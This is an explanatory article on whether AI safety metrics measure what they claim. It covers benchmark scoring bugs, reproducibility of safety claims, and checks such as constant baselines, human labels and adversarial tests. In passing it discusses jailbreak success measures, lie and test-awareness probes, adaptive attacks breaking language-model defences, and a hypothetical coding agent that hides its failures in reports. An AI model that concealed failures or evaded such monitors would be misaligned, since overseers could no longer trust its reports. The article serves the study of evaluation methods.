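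Without a scaffold, 75.9% of responses counted as safe. A scaffold that gave the model simple tools lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, as did one that had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into sub-questions, has the model answer them separately and then combines the answers. It lowered the rate by 7.3 points. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, had helped to build the test software, but the drop was still 5.6 points when its results were excluded.

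Map-reduce seems to make models less safe, but part of the drop occurs because three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice and the sub-questions usually left out the answer options. In a sample of runs, only 8 of 423 sub-questions showed signs of answer options. When Gringras put the options back into every sub-question on two of the benchmarks, four of five models regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 regained nothing. The change also added an instruction to consider the options, so the gains may not come from the options alone.

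In a follow-up experiment, five models answered the same questions in both formats. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers on four of the experiment's five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ (bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

On sycophancy, the format changed which model came first, because it didn't shift every model's score equally. GPT-5.2 led the multiple-choice version with 57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6. The open-ended format raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.9 points to 60.0% and Opus's by 32.9 points to 75.0%, which put Opus first.

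This experiment changed both the question format and the grading method. A program read the letter from each multiple-choice answer, while an LLM judge graded the open-ended ones. The gaps could come from the models, the judge or both. Gringras suggests having people regrade the answers without knowing the judge's scores. The reversal is a problem for a developer choosing between models, whatever its cause.

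Averages over models can also hide large effects. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by just 0.4 points, because Opus got 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 got 18.8 points better.

### The pronoun that became an answer

Gringras also tested three software kits for building agents. Two of them, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, appeared to differ by 48 percentage points on factual questions about AI.

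When the scoring program couldn't find an answer in the usual way, it looked for a capital letter standing alone. Replies produced with CrewAI were typically a single letter, which caused no trouble. Replies produced with OpenAI's kit averaged 765 characters, and some opened with words like "I can determine that", so the program recorded "I" as the answer even though the only options were A and B. After Gringras restricted the search to the letters A to E, the gap fell from 48 points to 15. The paper attributes the remaining gap to how the replies were formatted. Rerunning the original program would have reproduced the 48-point gap.

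The study included a specification curve, a much more thorough kind of repetition that reruns an analysis under many combinations of defensible choices to see whether the conclusion survives. The main curve had 18 combinations, which varied the benchmarks included, the models included and the treatment of unreadable answers. Map-reduce lowered measured safety in all 18. But the curve did not vary the rule for finding a letter in a reply, so it could not expose a fault in that rule. Gringras found the fault by reading pairs of raw outputs. The main study was unaffected because its program accepted only letters that were real options.

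Reading the raw text also showed that the program had left the answer options out of the prompt for BBQ's bias questions. As a result, models never chose "unknown" with any of the three kits, which looked like a dramatic increase in bias.

An earlier version of the paper used keywords to detect refusals. Repeating the analysis with an LLM judge showed that keyword detection would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, the measured rate of information leaks in intermediate steps fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.

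The plan registered in advance included a sycophancy test whose questions were actually factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses a particular mechanism. Gringras noticed this, added a real sycophancy test and kept the old questions as a control. Registering a plan makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the desired result, but someone still has to check that the questions measure what they are meant to.

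### Seven models or eighteen

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues described a correlation that disappeared when they added more models. Across 18 models, the share of safe records that a model recognised on R-Judge had a correlation of +0.02 with its safety score on AgentHarm. Across the first seven, the correlation had been −0.64, which would have been easy to explain as a trade-off in which models that avoid harmful tasks also raise more false alarms.

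Seven models are too few for such an explanation. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, their Spearman correlation is zero on average, with a standard deviation of

1 / √(n − 1)

For seven models the standard deviation is 0.41, so a correlation of −0.64 is only about 1.6 standard deviations from zero. Wang and colleagues also drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

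The correlation for 18 models isn't very stable either. Leaving out a single developer's models moves it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. Models from one developer often have a lot in common, so these 18 may carry less information than 18 unrelated models would. More test questions wouldn't have helped much, since each benchmark already ranked the models consistently.

In the audit, the correlation between models' recognition of safe records in R-Judge and their MMLU scores was 0.85 for the first nine models but 0.16 for 20. Most readers would find 0.85 convincing, and anyone who reran the original nine models' data would have confirmed it.

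### Checking against HELM

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared its results with those of HELM, the public benchmark project, on 14 benchmarks that both used. On ten of them, the average Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74. On the other four, where a free-text answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, the average was 0.25.

HELM included worked examples in its prompts and used the setting that makes a model's answers least random, while the newer study gave no examples and allowed more randomness. For two Llama models, HELM also used the base versions, and the newer study used versions trained for chat.

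These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because only three models appeared in both projects. Without ties, a Spearman correlation for three models can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. The researchers also separated the four benchmarks from the rest because the benchmarks' rankings disagreed with HELM's, which guaranteed a lower average. The average of 0.25 therefore can't show on its own that answer format caused the disagreement.

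The raw outputs are better evidence. On one of the four, Llama 2 70B gave no answer that the program could score. On another, bAbI, models were prompted to answer with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a route with two steps, such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction would fail these questions, and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong. HELM's worked examples had shown models the expected form of an answer.

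### A reproducibility rule for safety claims

These checks require prompts, scoring code and raw outputs, which companies often keep private. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) argues that access to these materials is worst where it matters most. NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference, and the proposal covers papers that call a highly capable model safe enough, for example because its risks are below some threshold.

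Vishwarupe and colleagues call the problem an "evidential inversion". A paper on image recognition usually comes with code and a fixed test set, but a statement that outside testers found a model gave no dangerous help with weapons may come with neither the test procedure nor a reason for the threshold. The pattern is plausible, but their table ranking claims by consequence and reproducibility rests mostly on their judgement, not on a count of published claims.

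Under the proposal, authors would list every such claim, the evidence for it, and the exact version of the model and test setting. The strength of the conclusion would then depend on who can inspect the evidence:

- **Public:** anyone can rerun the test, so the claim has full support.
- **Controlled:** publication would be risky, so confidential reviewers inspect the material, and the claim has strong but qualified support.
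- **Restricted:** nobody outside can inspect it, so authors may mention the result as context but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold.

Controlled review is a reasonable answer to the objection that some tests are too dangerous to publish. Medical ethics boards already handle private patient data in a similar way. But few people are qualified to judge these tests, and some of them have ties to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude industry researchers from voting, require reviewers to step aside over recent collaborations, and log all access to the material.

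A pilot of at most five papers would take 40 to 60 hours of reviewers' time per paper, or 200 to 300 hours for five, which looks manageable. It would also need secure facilities, which the proposal relies on government AI safety institutes and other partners to provide. The paper acknowledges that capacity would limit controlled review.

Proprietary models are harder to deal with because a provider can change the model behind a name, so even complete code may not reproduce an old result. Wang and colleagues released logs that let others repeat their analysis, but they couldn't fully control which model versions a new run would use. Companies could also avoid the rule by publishing safety claims in their own reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's refusal to allow even confidential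 inspection. The first reply isn't very convincing, since their main example of missing evidence is Anthropic's reporting on Claude Mythos Preview, which the company published itself.

Access to the evidence would help expose invalid metrics only if reviewers examined how the metric works. In an invented case in the paper's appendix, a confidential panel notices that the LLM judge disagrees with people on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, and that the threshold calculation doesn't account for this. Rerunning the code would not have revealed that. But in the first year of the plan, ordinary reviewers would mainly check that the list of claims and the description of the test are present and coherent, so a well-documented paper with an invalid metric could pass.

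## Which checks would have caught each failure earlier?

A reviewer with full access to a safety test still needs to know what to look for. Seven kinds of check exposed nearly all the failures in the earlier sections. In most cases, someone could have run the decisive check as soon as the metric appeared.

| Metric (what it followed) | Start | Failure | Check that exposed it | Possible at the start? | Rough cost |
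|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective's toxicity score (identity words) | 2017 | 2017 | Decorrelated test set | Yes | Hours |
| Uncertainty tests with ROUGE-L labels (answer length) | 2023 | 2025 | Length as a trivial baseline, human labels | Yes | Almost nothing for the baseline, 1,800 human judgements |
| Summary faithfulness scores (shared words, stock phrases) | 2020–2023 | 2024 | Surface-feature baseline, harmless edits, adversarial phrases | Yes, with edits by hand | Days |
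| Guided Backpropagation (edges in the image) | 2014 | 2018 | Randomised model | Yes | One more set of maps |
| Interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders (how predictable a feature is) | 2023 | 2025 | Randomised model | Yes | More autoencoders and judge calls |
| "Unfaithfulness" of reasoning (whether the model knows the answer) | 2023 | 2024 | Comparison with accuracy | Yes, from the original results | One correlation |
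| Jailbreak success as non-refusal (useless replies) | 2023 | 2024 | Human labels | Yes | An afternoon for a first look, 6,805 judgements in full |
| F1 on R-Judge (saying "unsafe" often) | 2024 | 2026 | Constant baseline | Yes | One line of arithmetic |
| BBQ accuracy (probably reasoning) | 2021 | 2023–2026 | Comparison with related and unrelated measures | Partly | About 1,050 GPU-hours |
| Lie probes (obedience and other cues) | By 2023 | 2023–2026 | Decorrelated test sets | Yes, given a suspect | Thousands of model responses |
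| Test-awareness probes (quiz layout) | 2025 | 2026 | Decorrelated test set | Yes | Rewriting prompts for one small model |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) lists faithfulness scores from FactCC in 2020 to AlignScore in 2023. For sparse autoencoders, the starting date is 2023, when *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* appeared. The evidence in the BBQ row is also weaker than in the others, because it is correlational and nobody has yet changed bias and reasoning separately.

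The effort these checks require doesn't explain most of the delays. The easiest check in the table, scoring a constant answer on R-Judge, took about two years to appear in print. The link between "unfaithfulness" and accuracy was already visible in the 2023 paper that introduced the score. Gabriel and colleagues had set out sensitivity tests for faithfulness scores four years before Ramprasad and Wallace published their critique. BBQ is the main exception, because comparing model rankings requires many models and several other bias benchmarks, and fewer of both existed in 2021.

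### Checks that need no suspect

Some checks work even if nobody has guessed what the metric actually measures. The easiest is to compare the method with a trivial baseline. Researchers write down a few rules that ignore the property being measured, such as always giving the same answer, answering at random or ranking texts by length, and score them on the same data as the method. The method fails the check if it doesn't beat the best of these rules by more than the noise. If a constant answer gets a high score, the scoring formula is at fault, and a better method won't fix it.

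Randomising the model is one case of a more general test. Adebayo and colleagues point out that every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave its output the same. A user can reject a method if one of its invariances is incompatible with what they need. To test a metric, researchers can choose something the score has to depend on, destroy it, leave everything else alone and compute the score again. The metric fails if the score barely moves. Researchers would destroy the network's learned weights to test a saliency map, and they could pair each summary with the wrong article to test a faithfulness score.

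Another check is to have at least two people label each output in a sample, using the construct's definition and without seeing the metric's scores. The metric fails if it agrees with them much less than they agree with each other, or if its errors share an obvious feature, such as the swearing in most of Perspective's worst overestimates. At one minute per judgement, the 1,800 judgements in the uncertainty study would have taken 30 hours and the 6,805 in the jailbreak study about 113 hours.

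A first look needs far fewer. If a fault affects 5% of outputs, the chance that a person who reads 60 random ones sees it at least once is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95

Reading sixty outputs would have been enough to notice that most "successful" jailbreak replies were useless, although sixty are too few to rank two similar models.

### Checks that need a suspect

A decorrelated test set only works if researchers have identified the feature they need to separate from the construct. They then build four groups of examples, with and without the construct and with and without the feature. They measure how much the score changes when only the construct changes, and how much it changes when only the feature changes. The metric fails if the feature's effect on the score isn't much smaller than the construct's.

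In Devbunova's results for the standard test-awareness probe, the share of prompts classified as "evaluation" changed by about 2 percentage points on average when the source changed but the layout didn't, and by about 97 when the layout changed but the source didn't.

Comparing a metric with related and unrelated measures also requires a rival explanation of what the metric measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* provides a relabelling statistic for this, which shows how much more closely a benchmark follows the rival construct than the one it claims to measure. Researchers resample whole model families and recalculate the statistic to see how much it depends on the choice of models. If the resulting 95% interval lies entirely above zero, the benchmark's label is in doubt.

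This is the most expensive check on the list. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips for that study. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost a little over $3,000, excluding staff time. They released their data, so a developer with a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and reuse the scores for everything else.

Length and ability are easy to suspect as confounders because they have misled researchers before. Santilli and colleagues warn that less obvious ones, such as writing style, are inherently hard to identify.

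### Searching for high scores without the property

In an adversarial check, someone tries to get a high score for output that lacks the property the metric is meant to measure, for instance by adding a fact-free phrase to a summary. The metric fails the check if this works with inputs that could plausibly occur in use or that a model could learn to produce in training.

The best-known example comes from image recognition, where changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier misclassify an image. Images changed in this way are called adversarial examples. Researchers measured defences against them by robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still gets right after an attack that may change each pixel only slightly, often by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard attacks follow gradients. They calculate how each pixel affects the classifier's error, shift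 the pixels a little in the direction that increases the error, and repeat.

A defence can get a high score without making the classifier any harder to fool. If it makes the gradients useless, the attack fails to find mistakes that the classifier still makes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect.

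Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient carries no useful information. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when the network classified an image, but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate gradients. The classifier's accuracy fell from 50% under the developers' own attack to 0% under the new one. The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked images. That version's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves on its own.

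Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. Of the nine defences they examined, they broke six completely and one partly. They couldn't refute the claims made for the other two, which both used adversarial training.

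"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists warning signs that anyone can check without inventing a new attack: a single-step attack does better than one that takes many small steps, an attacker without full access to the model does better than one with it, or an attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails, even though it could replace the whole image. The published results for thermometer encoding already showed the second sign. Adversarial examples made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the defended model cut it only to 80%.

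One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, however many others have failed. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend designing a final attack after the defence is complete, and compare this to evaluating a model on held-out test data. They also suggest counting an image as vulnerable if any of the attacks fools the classifier on it. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, although every image is vulnerable to one of them.

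*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describe how language model defences that withstood fixed attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them.

### Models whose true state is known

The most direct check is to test the metric on systems whose true state the researchers have set themselves. This is hard for something like honesty but fairly easy for knowledge, since researchers control what they teach a model. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) used this check on metrics of unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular data, such as private information or instructions for making weapons. A model that has supposedly forgotten something may just have stopped saying it.

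The team used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so no model could have known the facts beforehand. They taught 400 of these question-answer pairs to 30 versions of a small Llama model, in the original form, in paraphrase or as biographies. Another 30 versions did not learn them. Some of these saw only the other 90% of the data, and others also saw wrong answers to the same questions or biographies of real celebrities. The team also varied learning rates and training lengths, so that a metric couldn't succeed by detecting an incidental effect of training. The AUROC shows how reliably a metric gives higher scores to models with the knowledge than to models without it.

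Dorna and colleagues ran two stress tests on models that had gone through unlearning. The first compressed the model by storing its weights with less precision, which can't add knowledge. A metric does badly on this test if it indicates that the knowledge is gone before compression but present afterward. The second retrained the model briefly on the forgotten data. If the metric rises faster than it does for a model that never had the knowledge, the knowledge was probably still there. For example, if the metric rises by 0.2 for the model that never had the knowledge and by 0.5 for the unlearned one, its score on the test is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

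| Metric | What it measures | AUROC | Compression | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | Preference for the right answer over a similar wrong one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| LOSS | Whether the model's confidence shows that it trained on the text | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Extraction Strength | How little of an answer the model needs in order to complete it | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact Memorization | Share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
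| ROUGE | Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrased Probability | Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

*OpenUnlearning* ranks 12 metrics, with Extraction Strength first overall, but sets no pass mark. If we require an AUROC of at least 0.9, six pass: Truth Ratio, Extraction Strength, Exact Memorization, LOSS and two others of the same kind as LOSS. Only the first three also reach 0.9 on the compression test, and no metric reaches 0.9 on all three tests.

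ROUGE did poorly because the answers are full sentences, and a model can match much of their wording without getting the fact right.

The models without the knowledge also provide a target score. On a combined forgetting score, where higher means less knowledge, a model that had never seen the data got 0.31. The unlearning method GradDiff got 0.97, far above that target. Dorna and colleagues ranked GradDiff last of eight methods when they included privacy metrics, which reward similarity to a model that never saw the data, and first when they left those metrics out. Even well-tested metrics can therefore produce a misleading ranking if someone assumes that higher is always better.

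This check probably took little compute. The team reports that experiments on the small model take about 15 minutes, and 30 training runs are enough for 60 models because each run supplies two. At that speed, the runs would take about seven and a half hours on one GPU. The stress tests needed roughly 400 additional models.

The main weakness is that the 60 models either learned the facts normally or never learned them. Unlearning can leave a model in between, with knowledge it still has but rarely shows, and a metric that separates the two groups could miss that remaining knowledge. The stress tests help, but they don't reveal how much any one model still knows.

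The test also covers only the facts the model was supposed to forget. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, generated new text that a model could have learned from the deleted data but that didn't closely resemble it, much as fan fiction draws on a novel without copying it. In 61.1% of scenarios, the average score on the new text differed from the score on the deleted data by more than half a standard deviation, usually suggesting less forgetting. If the goal is to remove knowledge of biological weapons, it is a failure if the model can still write about related subjects, but this may not matter if the goal is to delete private records.

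### A plan for an invented metric

Suppose a company wants to measure how honestly its coding agents admit failure. It gives each agent 200 programming tasks, and an LLM judge reads the agent's final report on each one. The score is

admission score = failed tasks that the agent reports as failed / all failed tasks

Before running any checks, the company should write down what it wants to conclude from the score. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend starting with the claim because broader claims need stronger evidence. For example, a reader can see whether a report mentions a failure, but concluding that the agent is honest about failure also requires evidence that it knew it had failed.

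The checks below are ordered from cheapest to most expensive, based on guesses about their costs. The thresholds are arbitrary, but the company should set them before it sees any results.

| Check | Cost | Result that stops use |
|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | Minutes | A rule that always admits failure scores as well as a good agent |
| Mismatched records: pair each report with the log of another task | A few dollars | The judge's verdicts barely change |
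| Adversarial wording: add a vague caveat to reports that hide a failure | A few dollars | The judge counts more than 5% of them as admissions |
| Human labels on 60 random reports | A few hours | People disagree with the judge on more than six |
| Decorrelated tasks: vary report length and visible error messages | Days | Either feature changes the score more than a real admission does |
| Known agents: train copies to admit or to hide failures | Days of GPU time | The AUROC between the two groups is below 0.9 |
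| Comparison of 20 agents | Weeks | The score follows general ability more closely than it follows other honesty tests |

The metric fails the first check. If an agent fails 80 of the 200 tasks, a rule that adds "this task failed" to every report scores 80/80, or 100%. The formula leaves out the 120 successes, so false admissions don't lower the score. The company could instead average the share of failures that the agent reports as failures and the share of successes that it reports as successes. The rule would then score (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, and an agent would have to score clearly higher.

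An agent can only admit a failure it has noticed, and error messages help it notice. If an agent admits 90% of its failures when an error message appears and 30% when none does, its overall score depends heavily on how many tasks produce messages. A stronger agent that tests its own code would also look more honest, because it would see more error messages. The company could count only failures where the log shows that the agent saw the error, which would bring the score closer to measuring honesty.

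Copies trained to hide failures may also be easier to detect than an agent that learned to do so on its own, as Cooney's probes were better at detecting models told to lie than models with hidden beliefs. A low AUROC in the known-agents check should therefore rule out using the metric, but a high one is only moderate evidence that the metric works.

The last check can only detect large differences. For 20 unrelated agents, the Spearman correlation between two measures has a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23, so a gap of 0.1 between two correlations could easily be due to chance.

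Running the cheap checks first saves money, because if the metric fails one, the later checks are pointless until someone repairs it. But each repair gives the company a chance to adjust the metric until it passes. The company should hold back one check, preferably an adversarial one by people who didn't build the metric, and run it only on the final version. Data from a metric that fails may still be usable because, as Salaudeen and colleagues stress, evidence that is too weak for a broad claim may support a narrower one. Here the company might report only how often the agent's final message mentions an error that appeared in the log.

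### Hindsight

Developers who ran a fixed set of checks, without knowing where to look, would probably have caught six of the 11 failures in the first table: R-Judge, Guided Backpropagation, the sparse autoencoder scores, the reasoning score, jailbreak success and the uncertainty tests. They would have tested constant answers, answer length and, where possible, a random network, measured the correlation with accuracy, and had a person read 60 outputs. Catching the other five failures mostly depended on someone suspecting a particular feature, and few people would have guessed in 2023 that a lie probe might respond to disobedience.

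Even six may be too high a count. Bricken and colleagues ran the random-network check on single-layer models in 2023, and the result was falsely reassuring. Heap and colleagues found the problem only two years later, in larger models.

The 11 cases also can't show how often safety metrics fail, because the table includes only failures. Surveys of poor practice don't supply that rate either. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of their 210 benchmarks come with documentation of their blind spots, but that doesn't establish how many are invalid. Estimating a failure rate would require running the same checks on metrics chosen without regard to their results.

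Two studies in this section come close to measuring how often such metrics fail, and their results differ. Athalye and colleagues examined the defences at one conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access, except for two with mathematical guarantees. Seven of the nine they examined appeared robust because their gradients were unusable. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 existing metrics of forgetting, and all of them distinguished models with the knowledge from models without it much better than chance. The failure rate seems to depend a lot on the kind of metric and how hard the test is.

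### When the check is wrong

A sound metric can also fail a check, as Yona and Greenfeld argued about the random-network test. In another of their tasks, a network learned to detect whether the bottom half of a handwritten digit was missing. Even on intact digits, Guided Backpropagation's map for this network clearly differed from its map for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that how researchers randomise the weights also matters. Weak agreement with related benchmarks can likewise be a false alarm if the construct has several parts.

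Running more checks makes false alarms more likely. If each of seven independent checks wrongly fails 5% of sound metrics, about 30% of them (1 − 0.95⁷) will fail at least one check. Most failures should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone drops the metric. The constant baseline is an exception, because a high score for a rule that ignores its input follows from the formula and can't be a false alarm.

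A check can miss errors it wasn't designed to find. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail (a filter that blocks harmful requests or replies) whose measured benefit depended on what it was allowed to read during the test. With the same attack, prompts and judge, changing the text in one internal slot changed whether the benefit was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none. A stronger attack wouldn't have exposed this error, which came from the text the guardrail was given.
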